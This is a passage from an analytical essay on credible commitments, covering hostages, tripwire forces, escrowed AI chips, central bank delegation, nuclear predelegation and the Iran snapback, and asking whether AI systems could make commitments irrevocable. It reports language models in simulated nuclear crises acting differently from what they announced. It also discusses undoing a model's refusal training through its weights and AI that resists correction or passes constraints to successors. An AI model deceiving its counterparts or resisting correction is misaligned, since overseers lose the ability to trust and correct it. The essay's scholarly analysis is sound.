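Reiter explains that when Greek city-states exchanged hostages, a side that broke the peace could expect the other to kill the hostages it had given. The arrangement depends on the holder's willingness to carry out the threat as much as on the giver's fear of it. In 1152, King Stephen of England was besieging Newbury Castle and granted its commander, John Marshal, a truce so that John could ask his own side for permission to surrender. John handed over his young son William as a hostage, then used the truce to bring in men and supplies. According to a verse biography of William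 written in the 1220s, Stephen threatened to hang the boy, and John answered that he still had the hammer and anvils to make better sons. Stephen could not bring himself to hang William.

John may have meant what he said, in which case the hostage was worth too little to him. Or he may have judged, correctly, that the king was too soft-hearted to carry out the threat. A hostage therefore shifts part of the credibility problem to the holder, because the giver's promise is believable only if the holder's threat is believable too.

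In *Credible Commitments* (1983), the economist Oliver Williamson applied the idea of hostages to business. A supplier may hesitate to build a plant that is useful only for one customer's orders, because the customer could later cancel. The customer has a reason not to cancel if it leaves something valuable with the supplier and would lose it by cancelling. Demanding such a hostage also deters customers who expect to cancel, so it helps with private information as well as time inconsistency. But the supplier might provoke a cancellation in order to keep the hostage, so the best hostage is something the giver values highly and the holder has no use for. Williamson gave the example of a king who loves two daughters equally and would be wise to offer the plainer one, because the holder would be less tempted to keep her.

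### Soldiers as hostages

Since 1945 the most important hostages of this kind have been soldiers. Schelling's example in *Arms and Influence* (1966) was West Berlin, deep inside Communist East Germany. He asked what 7,000 American troops could do there and answered, "Bluntly, they can die." Such a "tripwire" force is too small to stop an invasion, but an attacker would have to kill some of its members, and their deaths are supposed to bring their country into the war.

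A tripwire is cheap, so it appeals to a president who wants to cut military spending. Dan Reiter and Paul Poast think governments expect far too much of tripwires. In *The Truth About Tripwires* (2021), they advise the United States either to send forces large enough to shift the local balance of power on their own or not to count on deterrence.

Poast and Reiter (2021), in *Death Without Deterrence, or Why Tripwire Forces Are Not Enough*, argue that a small tripwire force has two weaknesses. It cannot stop attackers from taking what they want and digging in, so attackers who expect a quick success will strike anyway. The deaths of its soldiers may also fail to provoke a wider intervention.

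The first weakness makes the second worse. In the game, the deaths have to add more than 90 to the cost of giving way before the ordinary defender will fight. If the attacker has already captured the territory and retaking it would raise the cost of fighting from 100 to 150, the deaths have to add more than 140. A larger force makes the attack less likely to succeed and the war less costly to the defender, so it relies less on anger at home to deter an attack.

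Korea provides an unusually close comparison. RealClearWorld's *The Truth About Tripwires* (2021), a summary of the same research, lists the successful American attempt to deter North Korea in 1949 among its cases. At the end of June that year, the United States withdrew its last combat troops, about 7,500 men, and left some 500 military advisers. North Korea invaded a year later. The American advisers' lives were at risk, as a tripwire requires, but their presence did not deter the attack.

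Troop numbers alone can't account for the invasion, because other things had changed in the meantime. The Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb, the Communists had won the civil war in China, and the American secretary of state had publicly left South Korea outside the line that the United States would automatically defend. The American commitment turned out to be real, since the United States intervened within days, but North Korea had not believed in it.

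It is also doubtful that soldiers' deaths always lead to a wider war. In October 1983 a truck bomb in Beirut killed 241 American servicemen, and about four months later President Reagan ordered the marines out of the city. The case shows that a government can respond to such a loss by leaving, but not what would have happened in Berlin, because the marines were peacekeepers in a civil war and no ally's survival was at stake.

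It is hard to tell whether a tripwire worked where no attack came. West Berlin survived the Cold War, but an attacker there also had to worry about nuclear weapons and the much larger American army in West Germany. If the garrison's deterrent effect came from those forces, a similar garrison without them would deter much less.

### AI chips in escrow

Escrow is the commercial successor to the hostage. A third party holds an asset and returns it only if the owner meets certain conditions. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could use escrow to support a promise not to threaten its rivals' survival with powerful AI. In Quek's classification the deposit is a reducible cost, because the state hands it over now and gets it back by keeping its word.

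A deposit burdens an honest state less than most peaceful gestures do, because the state expects to recover it. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, argues that showing peaceful intentions is harder for a state than showing resolve, partly because the available signals often leave even an honest state more vulnerable. A state that sincerely wants peace may therefore refuse to send them, which makes it hard to tell apart from an aggressive one. A deposit's terms can also specify exactly which promise it supports, whereas a rival may struggle to tell what a general act of cooperation was about.

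In Patell and Guest's model, the deposit must be at least as large as the gain from breaking the promise. Aggressive and restrained governments then both make the deposit and keep their word, so the rival no longer needs to know which kind it faces. But dominance over all other countries could be worth an enormous amount, and powerful AI might make the country so rich that a deposit that hurts today would seem trivial later. As possible remedies, Patell and Guest mention increasing the deposit as the economy grows or depositing things that AI would not make more plentiful, such as treasured historical artefacts.

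Choosing when to repay the deposit is just as awkward. If the holder returns it on a fixed date, an aggressive government can wait for that date and attack the next day. Repaying it some years after the country reaches a certain level of AI capability would at least give its rivals a period of relative safety, in which they might catch up or negotiate.

Patell and Guest's more ingenious proposal is a deposit that never has to be returned. The United States could house a large number of AI chips in a country over which it has little control and use them remotely for as long as it kept its promise. If it broke the promise, the host could seize or destroy them. Remote use makes a permanent deposit much easier to accept, but it would also let the United States use the chips to plan an attack the deposit was supposed to prevent, unless the host could see what the chips were doing. Chips also lose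 value as better ones appear, so the United States would have to keep replacing them for the deposit to remain an effective guarantee.

Williamson's warning about holders who want to keep the hostage also applies to AI chips. The chips are as useful to the host as to their owner, so a host with ambitions of its own would have a motive to falsely accuse the owner of a breach. That motive would be weaker if the chips were built to stop working once the owner lost control of them. The owner would still suffer the loss, but the host would gain little from seizing them.

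The owner might also take the deposit back by force. Medieval hostages sometimes escaped. In 1363 Louis of Anjou, a hostage for the ransom of his father, John II of France, left English custody at Calais and did not return. A state strong enough to overwhelm its rivals could presumably overwhelm the country holding its chips. As a partial solution, Patell and Guest propose that the host destroy the chips as soon as it notices an attack, so that the aggressor would have to strike both places at once.

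These difficulties compound. Let G be the gain from breaking the promise and D the value of the deposit to its owner. If h is the chance that the holder tries to impose the penalty and r is the chance that the owner prevents it, the owner expects to lose h(1 − r)D by breaking its word. The deposit is large enough only if h(1 − r)D is at least G. If the gain is $100 billion, the holder is 80 percent likely to try to impose the penalty, and the owner has an even chance of preventing it, the deposit must be worth at least $250 billion.

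Patell and Guest call the idea speculative and think the United States is very unlikely to agree to it today. Agreement would become more plausible if US leaders came to see a preventive attack as a serious danger.

### What a machine would do differently

Building a machine to carry out a commitment costs money, so it could be a sunk-cost signal. The signal is probably weak, because states are already buying AI for their armed forces and a rival will learn little from spending that would have happened anyway. Patell and Guest make a similar point about research into making AI models follow their written specifications, which companies and governments want for their own reasons. A rival can learn about the commitment only from the extra cost of making a useful system binding.

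An expensive machine may deter challengers simply because it is expensive. Suppose it has a hidden off switch, as the challenger suspects. If the machine costs 5, ordinary defenders will buy it too, so buying it doesn't show resolve. If it costs 15, only resolute defenders will buy it and challengers will stay away, but burning 15 would have deterred them just as well.

The stronger case for a machine is that it changes what will happen. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, credits Fearon with separating signalling, which sunk costs do, from commitment, which tied hands do. An irrevocable machine is purely a commitment. Resolute and timid governments that install the same machine will respond to a challenge in the same way, so a rival that trusts the machine doesn't need to know which kind of government it faces. The machine also has the drawback of tied hands. In the table above,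 it would produce the figures in the last row, with the fewest losses for defenders but 80 wars per 1,000 crises.

A machine has an advantage over a hostage because no person has to carry out the penalty. John Marshal could gamble on Stephen's mercy, and a country holding American chips might give in to threats or accept a bribe. A system that locks or destroys an asset when it registers a breach has no holder to threaten, bribe or ask for mercy. Patell and Guest describe one version as an escrow in which the mechanism replaces the third party.

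But a hostage is credible partly because someone else holds it. If the machine is kept at home, the government it is meant to bind can order engineers to disable it or quietly build a replacement. In the escrow formula, automation brings h close to 1, but keeping the system at home may raise r. If the government has a 90 percent chance of disabling the machine in time, the penalty takes effect in only one breach in ten, and the asset at stake would have to be worth $1 trillion to offset a $100 billion gain from a breach.

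If the state puts both the chips and the automatic lock abroad, and its chance of stopping the penalty stays at one half, the necessary deposit falls from $250 billion with a human holder to $200 billion. The machine accounts for that $50 billion difference, and the rest of the credibility comes from placing something valuable out of reach, as rulers did when they gave their sons as hostages. Replacing the human holder also has a drawback, because a person who might lose his nerve might also notice that the alarm was false.

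## Handing the decision to other people and institutions

A government that doubts its own future resolve can hand the decision to someone who will not share its second thoughts. States delegated decisions to people and institutions long before they could use computers, and these delegates are the closest precedent for entrusting a commitment to a machine. Economists have studied one of them, the independent central bank, for decades, and much of their debate is about whether a delegate can bind the government that appoints it.

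### The strict central banker

*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) showed how a well-meaning and well-informed government can defeat its own plans. Suppose it wants nobody to live on a flood plain and announces that it will not build levees there. People know that once there are houses on the plain, protecting them will be the government's best choice. So they build the houses, and the army's engineers then build the levees. A law against building houses there would have avoided the expense.

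Their main example is inflation. In their model, unemployment falls below its normal rate only when inflation is higher than people expected. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each point of unexpected inflation lowers unemployment by half a point. The harm from inflation grows with its square, so that 1 percent inflation is as bad as an eighth of a point of unemployment and 2 percent is as bad as half a point. If everyone expects stable prices, the government does best to create 2 percent inflation, which lowers unemployment by a full point and does only as much harm as half a point of unemployment. But people can work this out, so they come to expect 2 percent. Unemployment then stays at its normal rate, and the country still has 2 percent inflation.

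Rogoff (1985), in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, proposed appointing a central banker who dislikes inflation more than society does. In the example, a banker who dislikes it twice as much would choose 1 percent inflation, and people would expect that rate. But after a large shock, a banker preoccupied with prices lets employment swing too far, so Rogoff concluded that the ideal banker gives inflation a large but finite weight. Leaders have a similar reason not to bind their country too tightly to a war.

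### The decision to leave the delegate alone

A government that can appoint a strict central banker can usually also remove one. The economist Bennett McCallum made this objection in *Two Fallacies Concerning Central Bank Independence* (1995). He argued that a government that cannot bind itself also cannot commit to respecting the central bank's contract. In his view, such contracts "merely relocate" the temptation to break a promise rather than removing it.

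The inflation example shows how strong the temptation to overrule a delegate is. Once people expect the banker to deliver 1 percent inflation, the government would still prefer 2 percent, and overruling the banker would benefit it as much as cutting unemployment by an eighth of a point. If the banker insisted on zero inflation, the gain would be half a point. A stricter delegate would do more good if left alone, but the government has more reason to interfere. Suppose that overruling a banker causes political trouble equivalent to a quarter of a point. The government then overrules the strict banker but tolerates the moderate one, and the public, expecting this, believes only the moderate one. Jensen (1997), in *Credibility of Optimal Monetary Delegation*, found that delegation does nothing for credibility if the government can change its delegate without penalty. A penalty for changing the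 delegate improves on a bad outcome, but in Jensen's model it makes the best policy less credible.

McCallum is right that delegation relocates the problem, but overruling a central bank may be much harder than printing money. In *Social Institutions for Overcoming Monetary Policy Credibility Problems*, a paper given in December 1986, Rogoff argued that a central bank can be useful even if the legislature can revoke its charter, provided that revoking it takes time. People can see the change coming from committee hearings and debates, and inflation they expect does not reduce unemployment. In *Constitutions and Central Bank Independence*, Giordani and Spagnolo (2001) replied directly to McCallum that political institutions can slow down a change to the contract, reduce the gain from it or prevent it altogether. Their example is the European Central Bank, whose independence rests on a treaty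 that the member states can amend only if all of them ratify the change.

Delay protects a delegate only if somebody wants to stall. Rogoff pointed out that nobody would do so if a legislature were unanimous about reversing the central bank. Inflation usually divides people because it helps debtors and hurts creditors. A military threat that has just failed may not divide them at all, since even the challenger in the crisis game from the first section wants the defender to give way.

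The protection also has to last as long as the temptation to break the commitment. That may be a few months for a central bank or minutes for a retaliatory strike, but a promise never to exploit a military advantage has to survive for decades and through many governments. In *The Institutions of Monetary Policy*, Mervyn King, then governor of the Bank of England, argued that a society cannot enforce its collective decisions on its successors, and should not want to, because nobody can describe every situation they will face. Rogoff thought it plausible that even a constitution lasts only because people fear the consequences of revoking it, which would make it a form of reputation.

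In *The Rationale for Independent Monetary Policy* (2010), McCallum nonetheless defended the independence of the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, against proposals in Congress to make it more responsive to politicians. He explained that looser policy raises employment within two or three months but raises inflation only after a year or two, so an impatient policymaker will always be tempted to loosen. A delegate with a longer horizon can behave better than its government without being bound to anything. This benefit is more modest than commitment and depends on the delegate's own judgement.

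### Whether the other side can read the instructions

A threat has to convince an opponent, who may know little about the delegate's orders. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* traces to Schelling the idea that an agent with irreversible instructions commits whoever sends him. *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts* (Koçkesen and Ok, 2002) uses a small example to show what the agent needs.

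Two people have $6 to divide. The first offers the second either $1 or $5, and if the second refuses, both get nothing. The second player would accept $1 if she decided for herself, so the first offers $1. But suppose she hires an agent for $1 to decide for her, and his contract pays him only if he rejects $1 or accepts $5. If the first player can read the contract, the first player offers $5, and she keeps $4 after paying the agent.

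If the first player cannot read the second player's contract, she has no reason to sign a tough one. A soft contract, which pays her agent for accepting any offer, serves her just as well if he makes the high offer of $5 and leaves her $1 better off if he makes the low one. The first player can see this. A low offer brings him $5 if the contract is soft and nothing if it is tough, while a high offer always brings him $1. He therefore makes the high offer only if he thinks the chance of a tough contract is at least 80 percent.

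Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, proved a general version of this result. If the opponent cannot see the contract, and everyone knows that the principal and agent could write one that leaves no conflict between them, then hiring an agent does not change the set of possible outcomes. Katz also described an exception that he thought would be typical in practice. Real contracts contain clauses meant only to motivate the agent or share risk, but these can also make the agent bargain harder. An opponent may guess that the contract contains such a clause without reading it.

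Even a published contract fails if the employer and agent can renegotiate it. Suppose the first player reads the tough contract and offers $1 anyway. The agent is about to refuse, which would leave his employer with nothing. The employer and agent would both do better under a new contract that lets the agent accept the dollar and pays him his old fee plus a few cents. A first player who expects this will make the low offer. Koçkesen and Ok assume that the contract cannot be renegotiated once the game has begun, and they limit their conclusion to cases where renegotiation is costly or difficult.

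Within that limit, they are more hopeful about hidden contracts than Katz was. Their first player cannot read the contract but can see that he is facing an agent. He may ask why the second player would pay an agent to accept an offer she would have accepted herself for nothing. If he reasons this way, he concludes that the contract is tough and offers $5. The inference is weaker for governments, which delegate for many ordinary reasons. An army may give a task to a field commander or a computer only to get it done faster.

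A military threat is also easier to make convincing than a demand for $5, because the challenger in the crisis game stays away at about 9 percent certainty, while the bargaining example requires 80 percent. Even a poorly documented delegate might deter an attack if the rival has no better reason to think that the orders are a bluff.

### A slightly blurred view

Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that even a slight chance of misreading a commitment can destroy all the advantage of making it first. An example from Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer (2014), in *How the Value of Information Shapes the Value of Commitment*, helps explain this result. Two firms decide how much to produce. If neither sees the other's choice, both produce a moderate amount and earn 6. If the leader visibly commits to a large output, the follower does best to cut back, and the leader earns 7.

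Now suppose that the follower learns the leader's output from a report that is wrong 1 time in 100. If the follower is certain that the leader has chosen the large output, it will dismiss a report of a moderate output as an error and cut its own output anyway. But then the leader can produce the moderate amount and earn 10, so the follower cannot be certain of the large output. The only outcome in which neither firm randomizes and neither could earn more by changing its own choice is the one where they earn 6 each, as if the leader had never committed.

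The same reasoning applies to a state that installs a dangerous automatic weapon for rivals to inspect. If the rivals are already sure that the weapon is real, they will explain away an inspector's doubts, and the state can avoid the danger by installing a fake. Morgan and Vardy (2013), in *The Fragility of Commitment*, reached a similar result for cases where looking takes a little effort or money, since nobody spends either to check what they already believe. The target of a threat may also not want to look. Leskelä, in *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, observes that if verifying a commitment takes effort from both sides, a partner in a deal has a reason to make that effort, but a victim of extortion does not.

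In *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, Eric van Damme and Sjaak Hurkens show that Bagwell's result depends on neither player choosing at random. If the players can randomize, the game also has an equilibrium in which the leader nearly always commits and the follower nearly always believes the report. As errors in the report become rarer, this equilibrium approaches the one in which the follower sees the leader's move perfectly. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer object to the assumption that the follower is certain of the leader's move before seeing the report. They argue that real opponents are never completely sure, so the report is useful to them and commitment is therefore useful to the leader.

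Huck and Müller (1998) tested the dispute in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, in which students in Berlin played a similar game for small sums of money. When the report was 99 percent accurate, 13 of 20 leaders committed in the first round and 19 in the fifth. When it was 90 percent accurate, only 7 of 20 committed at first, but 14 did by the end. Followers ignored a report of commitment in only 16 of 212 cases. Leaders learned to expect this and kept most of their advantage.

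That is good evidence against Bagwell's prediction for people who have had some practice, but states may get none. The first government to rely on a threat delegated to a machine would be like the students in the first round, when most of those with the less accurate report did not try to commit.

### Commanders with permission to launch

Military officers with advance authority to use nuclear weapons are the human delegates most like an automated threat. In 1954 the United States announced a policy of massive retaliation, under which even minor aggression against an ally could bring a general nuclear war. Reiter recounts Schelling's concern that the policy would leave Washington to choose between suicide and surrender, and that its enemies would expect surrender. Giving officers advance authority takes part of that choice away from Washington.

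President Eisenhower gave some senior commanders such authority in the late 1950s, for use if an attack left no time or no means to reach the president. His successors continued the arrangement, but the government kept it secret, and the documents became public only decades later. The orders made retaliation more likely if Washington was destroyed. As a way of convincing Moscow, however, they had the weakness Katz identified, because Soviet leaders could only guess at them. In 1962, by contrast, Kennedy tightened control over American nuclear weapons in Europe by ordering locks that would prevent anyone on the spot from firing them without a code.

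Britain's arrangement is closer to Koçkesen and Ok's model, which has a visible agent and a hidden contract. Each new prime minister writes letters by hand to the commanders of the country's nuclear-armed submarines, telling them what to do if an attack has wiped out the government. Officials destroy the letters unopened when the prime minister leaves office. The public knows the letters exist, but only the prime minister knows what they say, so an attacker cannot rule out retaliation.

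The letters also avoid McCallum's objection, because by the time a commander opens one, nobody is left in London to change the instructions. This works only for a threat to avenge the government's own destruction. A prime minister who promised to defend an ally would still be alive to reconsider, and could order the submarine home.

North Korea made its delegation public in a law of September 2022, which provides for an automatic and immediate nuclear strike if an attack endangers the command of its nuclear forces. Foreign governments can read the law but not the operational orders behind it, and they cannot tell whether the officers would obey. A commander told to launch has to decide whether to kill a very large number of people, perhaps after his own country is already lost. Some rivals may reasonably doubt that every officer would do it.

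### A rule that restored sanctions on Iran

A government can also delegate to a rule. In 2015 Iran agreed with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States to limit its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. Western governments wanted the sanctions to return if Iran cheated, but Russia or China could veto any new ones in the United Nations Security Council.

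Resolution 2231, which endorsed the agreement, dealt with this through a provision that diplomats called the snapback. A participant in the agreement could notify the Council of "significant non-performance" by Iran. The Council then had 30 days to pass a resolution continuing the relief. If it did not, six earlier resolutions, passed between 2006 and 2010, would apply again. Any permanent member could therefore end the relief by vetoing the new resolution, but none could use its veto to keep the relief in place.

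The United States was the first to try it. Although it had left the agreement in 2018, it notified the Council in August 2020, arguing that the resolution still named it as a participant. Thirteen of the other fourteen Council members rejected this argument. Washington announced in September that the sanctions were back, but almost no other government treated them as in force.

By then Iran was exceeding the agreed limits, and from 2021 it enriched uranium to 60 percent, although the agreement's limit was 3.67 percent. France, Germany and the United Kingdom still waited until 28 August 2025 to give notice, less than two months before the provision was due to expire on 18 October. They offered to postpone the deadline if Iran returned to negotiations, let inspectors back in and accounted for its enriched uranium, but the two sides reached no deal. On 19 September a resolution to continue the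 relief won four votes when it needed nine. A week later, a Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay also won four.

The old resolutions came back into force at 00:00 GMT on 28 September. They impose an arms embargo, a ban on enriching uranium, restrictions on ballistic missile work, asset freezes and travel bans. The next day, the European Union restored its own, broader sanctions, including a ban on buying Iranian crude oil.

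Iran, Russia and China refused to recognise any of this. They argued that the three European states had themselves failed to honour the agreement and had not followed its procedure for disputes, so their notice was invalid. On 18 October, Iran, Russia and China declared that Resolution 2231 and its provisions had expired. Russia and China are among the countries most able to sell Iran weapons, so an arms embargo is much weaker if they ignore it.

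The rule achieved something an ordinary promise could not, because without it Russia or China would almost certainly have vetoed the return of the sanctions. But the only decision it removed was the vote to impose them. European governments still chose when to complain, and they delayed for years. Other governments then had to judge whether the complaint was valid. A complaint under the same wording had restored nothing in 2020, but one in 2025 restored a great deal. Customs officers and banks in each country then had to apply the sanctions, on orders from governments that might not accept them.

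The threat also failed to get Iran to accept the European terms, although it was credible and was carried out. American sanctions had already done much of the economic damage that Iran had to fear, so the penalty, though certain, was too small to persuade it.

An AI system that sent the notice as soon as it detected excess enrichment would have avoided the years of European hesitation. But it would not have persuaded Moscow that the notice was valid, or inspected ships. An automatic rule is most dependable when it can take effect without further cooperation, for example when a system holds an asset and can destroy it.

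### A delegate with no career and no office

A machine would have to pass the same tests as these delegates, but it would be a very different kind of agent.

Outsiders judge a human delegate partly by what that person wants. Critics objected that the public can never be sure of a central banker's preferences, and Rogoff replied by pointing to evidence such as past statements, choice of career and whether the banker's friends are other bankers. A machine has no such personal history, but its makers could let rivals test it, thousands of times if necessary, which nobody can do with a submarine commander. Leskelä warns, however, that a delegate as complex as its principal may be no easier to understand, even if its goals are different. One remedy she suggests is to train the delegate for a single bargaining situation and let the other side see the details of the training. Enforcing the result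 could still require a more general system that outsiders understand less well.

A machine also has no family to threaten, no pension to lose and no dread of the war it may start, which removes the doubt about whether an officer would really launch. A loyal officer will carry out a terrible order, but will also obey a last-minute order to stand down, which is what a rival hopes for. A machine has no loyalty, but it will stand down just as readily if its builders make it accept any properly authenticated order.

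Compared with a human official, a machine most lacks an independent position. In August 2025 President Trump announced that he was dismissing Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve. Cook sued, and the courts left her in office while they considered the case. The law protects such officials from dismissal without cause, and they have colleagues, lawyers and a public voice. They can also resign if the pressure becomes too great, which will alert investors to it. An AI system in a defence ministry has none of these protections, and engineers could rewrite its instructions without a rival ever learning of it.

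## The argument that a machine is more credible, premise by premise

An advocate of delegation can reply that the defence ministry should have built a system its engineers could not quietly rewrite. Suppose that a small nuclear power threatens to retaliate if a much larger state invades. The larger state knows that the missiles work, but doubts that a leader whose cities are still standing would fire them and lose those cities in return. So the small state hands the decision to a machine that fires when a published trigger occurs. It lets foreign inspectors study the machine and keeps no means of stopping it. The larger state can no longer bet that a leader would decide not to fire, and only has to judge whether the machine works, as it would with any other weapon.

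Spelled out, this argument has five premises:

1. Other states doubt the commitment because they expect a human to break it when the time comes.
2. The machine will do what its terms say.
3. The state cannot revoke the machine.
4. Other states can verify what the machine will do and that nobody can revoke it.
5. Their belief in the machine does not rest on the older tools, such as a leader's fear of voters.

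If all five premises are true, the machine adds credibility that the state could not have gained another way. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, cites experiments suggesting that nuclear threats may be more credible when automated systems back them, because humans then have less control.

### Which machines the argument suits

Leskelä classified the ways that advanced AI systems could make credible commitments when bargaining with each other. Her classification also applies to a state that uses a machine to deal with other states.

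| Approach | Why others might believe the commitment | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual transparency | Each side can read the other's code or design | Today's AI systems are too large and disorderly to read in this way |
| Central arbitrator | The parties jointly build a more capable system that checks their intentions | It would be expensive, and might still fail to understand them |
| Network of trust | Parties that understand each other vouch for each other to the rest | It depends on similar designs or a shared history |
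| Automatic device | The mechanism is so simple that outsiders can see what it will do | It is rigid and cannot express most agreements |
| Delegate with other aims | The delegate has its own incentive to carry out the commitment | Outsiders may find it as hard to read as its owner |
| Repeated dealings | Breaking a promise would spoil future deals | It fails if one party can eliminate the others |

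Leskelä looks for a method that can express many kinds of commitment, works for AI systems of different designs and is worth the resources it takes. Each approach has serious drawbacks. An arbitrator, for example, would need to be much more capable than the systems it judged, and nobody knows by how much. Biologists have mapped the 302 nerve cells of a tiny worm and still cannot fully predict its behaviour, though this is partly because the map shows the connections but not their strengths.

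The small nuclear power needs an automatic device. Leskelä thinks simple mechanisms of this kind suit destructive threats, because a state making such a threat cannot count on the target to help with verification. But a sensor and a switch cannot apply a treaty that forbids "aggression" or requires "fair" access to a fishery. Those terms need interpretation, and a machine that can interpret language is much harder for outsiders to predict.

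### What other states doubt

A suicidal threat fits the argument well, because everyone can see why a leader would hesitate to carry it out. So does a promise of restraint from a state that may become dominant. Patell and Guest point out that rivals may expect such a state to become more aggressive as dominance comes within reach. Its leaders could be sincere and still fail to reassure anyone, because they have never held that much power. Fixing the terms of the promise in advance would address this doubt directly.

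In Payne's study, three language models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) played the leaders of rival nuclear states in 21 simulated crises. In the games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 had the larger nuclear arsenal but lost every game against the other two models. It lost because they had learned that it would not use its weapons, so a threat that would be carried out automatically might have helped it.

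But many commitments are doubtful for other reasons. If the challenger in the crisis game thinks the defender's missiles have only a 5 percent chance of working, it will challenge even a defender that is certain to launch them, because the chance of a nuclear strike is below the 9 percent threshold. Disagreement about a commitment's terms is just as hard to remove by automation, as the dispute over restoring sanctions on Iran shows.

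Doubts about capability are easier to settle by other means. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) observe in *Verification for International AI Governance* that a state can prove it has a capability by demonstrating it. It can test a missile in public, but it cannot demonstrate that its leader would start a suicidal war. Delegation therefore addresses doubt about the leader's willingness, which is the hardest to remove by demonstration, although a state that has never tested its missiles should probably do so before it delegates.

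A threat may fail even when the opponent believes it, because the opponent may decide to fight anyway. In Payne's games, opponents de-escalated after only 25 percent of the nuclear-level moves, which ranged from alerts to strikes. When Claude played a copy of itself, each side rated the other as highly credible, yet the game reached nuclear use by the fourth turn. Language models may be unusually stubborn opponents, though, since none of them chose a single concession in any game.

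### Whether the machine does what its terms say

Engineers can list every response of a simple rule, such as one that locks an account when a meter passes a certain value, though the rule may still fail because a part breaks or someone chose the wrong value. They cannot do this for a language model, whose behaviour comes from training on enormous amounts of text. It may interpret an instruction in a way its owner did not expect, make a mistake, or refuse.

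*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) measured how consistently eight language models answer questions about nuclear policy. In 76 of its scenarios, a model advised a nuclear-armed state in a crisis and chose between doing nothing, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear weapons. Each model answered every question five times, with the options in random order. All five answers agreed for only 43 percent of the crisis questions. For 24 percent, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

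The answers also depended on which country the model was advising. In otherwise identical scenarios, the eight models recommended nuclear threats or strikes an average of 31 percent of the time for North Korea and 10 percent for the United States. Some of this gap may reflect real differences in military doctrine. In a small sample of questions, the researchers let models reject all the listed options, and the models did so in 12 of 64 crisis responses. Across all topics, the alternatives the models proposed mostly combined the listed options or attached conditions to them. That may be sensible advice, but a state hands a commitment to a machine precisely to rule out new last-minute conditions.

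Payne's games tested something closer to a commitment. On each turn, a model announced an action and then chose one, which could be different. The action matched the announcement about 70 percent of the time. Gemini did what it had announced only half the time. Claude's actions matched its announcements 84 percent of the time when the stakes were low, but 60 percent of its most escalatory actions went further than it had announced.

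Neither study shows that a model would disobey fixed terms. Jensen and colleagues asked for judgements on dilemmas with no correct answer, using a setting that makes a model's answers vary. Payne's rules allowed bluffing, and a model could win by surprising its opponent. Developers have since released newer models. The results show what to expect from a model with discretion, so they count most heavily against proposals that rely on a machine's judgement in a crisis.

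Defenders of the machine have two good replies. A state can confine the learned model to a narrow task, such as recognising tanks in satellite images, and use a simple rule to determine the response from the count. Deterrence also requires much less consistency than these studies tested for. If a model carried out a threat in only two runs out of five, the challenger would face a 40 percent chance of a fight, far above 9 percent.

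Outsiders could estimate that figure by testing the model. If it carries out its terms in all of 300 independent trials, they can be about 95 percent confident that it fails less than 1 percent of the time under those conditions. But the rate could be very different under other conditions. In Payne's games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 crossed the threshold of using tactical nuclear weapons 17 percent of the time, and in games with a deadline it did so every time. Payne cautions that the two sets of games also had different scenarios, so the deadline may not explain the whole change. Even so, inspectors who had tested the model only in the games without a deadline would have badly underestimated how often it crossed that threshold in the others.

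A machine that acts outside its terms also weakens the threat, because the challenger needs to know that holding back will keep it safe. Let p be the chance that the machine fires after a challenge and x the chance that it fires without one. The challenger expects 10 − 110p if it challenges and −100x if it does not, so it holds back only if p exceeds (10 + 100x)/110. Raising x from zero to 5 percent raises this threshold from about 9 percent to about 14 percent. If the machine is equally likely to fire in both cases, it deters nobody, because holding back does not make the challenger safer.

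### Whether the state can take the machine back

A state can cancel an automated threat by switching the machine off, but it cannot escape a promise not to attack that way. If it relies on an AI system that refuses to help with an attack, switching the system off still leaves it without help. It would need a different system that will help with the attack.

The state could retrain the old system. Patell and Guest note that anyone with access to a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) can cheaply undo its training to refuse. The state could also build a successor without the constraint, or run an unconstrained system alongside the constrained one. Or it could bypass the constraint, since a system that would never design a weapon might still help with general research that human engineers then use to make one.

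One possible remedy for the problem of successors is an AI system that helps build another only if the new one will carry the same constraint and pass it on. Patell and Guest consider this extremely difficult, because developers cannot yet reliably control the behaviour of even one generation. The remedy would also stop developers from changing a system's goals, an ability many safety researchers regard as essential for preventing accidents, and it could lock in badly chosen principles.

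AI companies are moving away from irrevocable machines. The October 2026 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, is built on faithfulness to human intent and keeps models under human oversight. Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, from September 2026, would require models to accept shutdown and to fail at a task rather than get round the rules, though Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training. A government that wanted an irrevocable machine would have to ask such companies for the behaviour they are trying to prevent, or build the machine itself. Jensen and colleagues report that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will stay in control of any decision to use nuclear weapons.

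The best answer to this difficulty is to put the lock in the hardware and leave the model correctable. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in an enclosure with a second processor that monitors all data going in and out. The chip's owner could load a set of rules that the owner could not then remove for a fixed time. During that time, the second processor would block any computation that broke the rules, whoever ordered it, and could prove to other states that the rules were in force. If someone tried to open the enclosure, the device would erase its secret keys and could also blow microscopic fuses to disable the chip permanently.

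The rules would still have to specify which corrections the owner may make. If the chip runs only the version of a model that inspectors have tested, nobody can repair a fault in the model, but if the chip accepts updates, an update could remove the constraint. Petrie and colleagues describe a solution in which several states must sign any change to the rules. But a rival would then have a say over repairs to the state's own systems.

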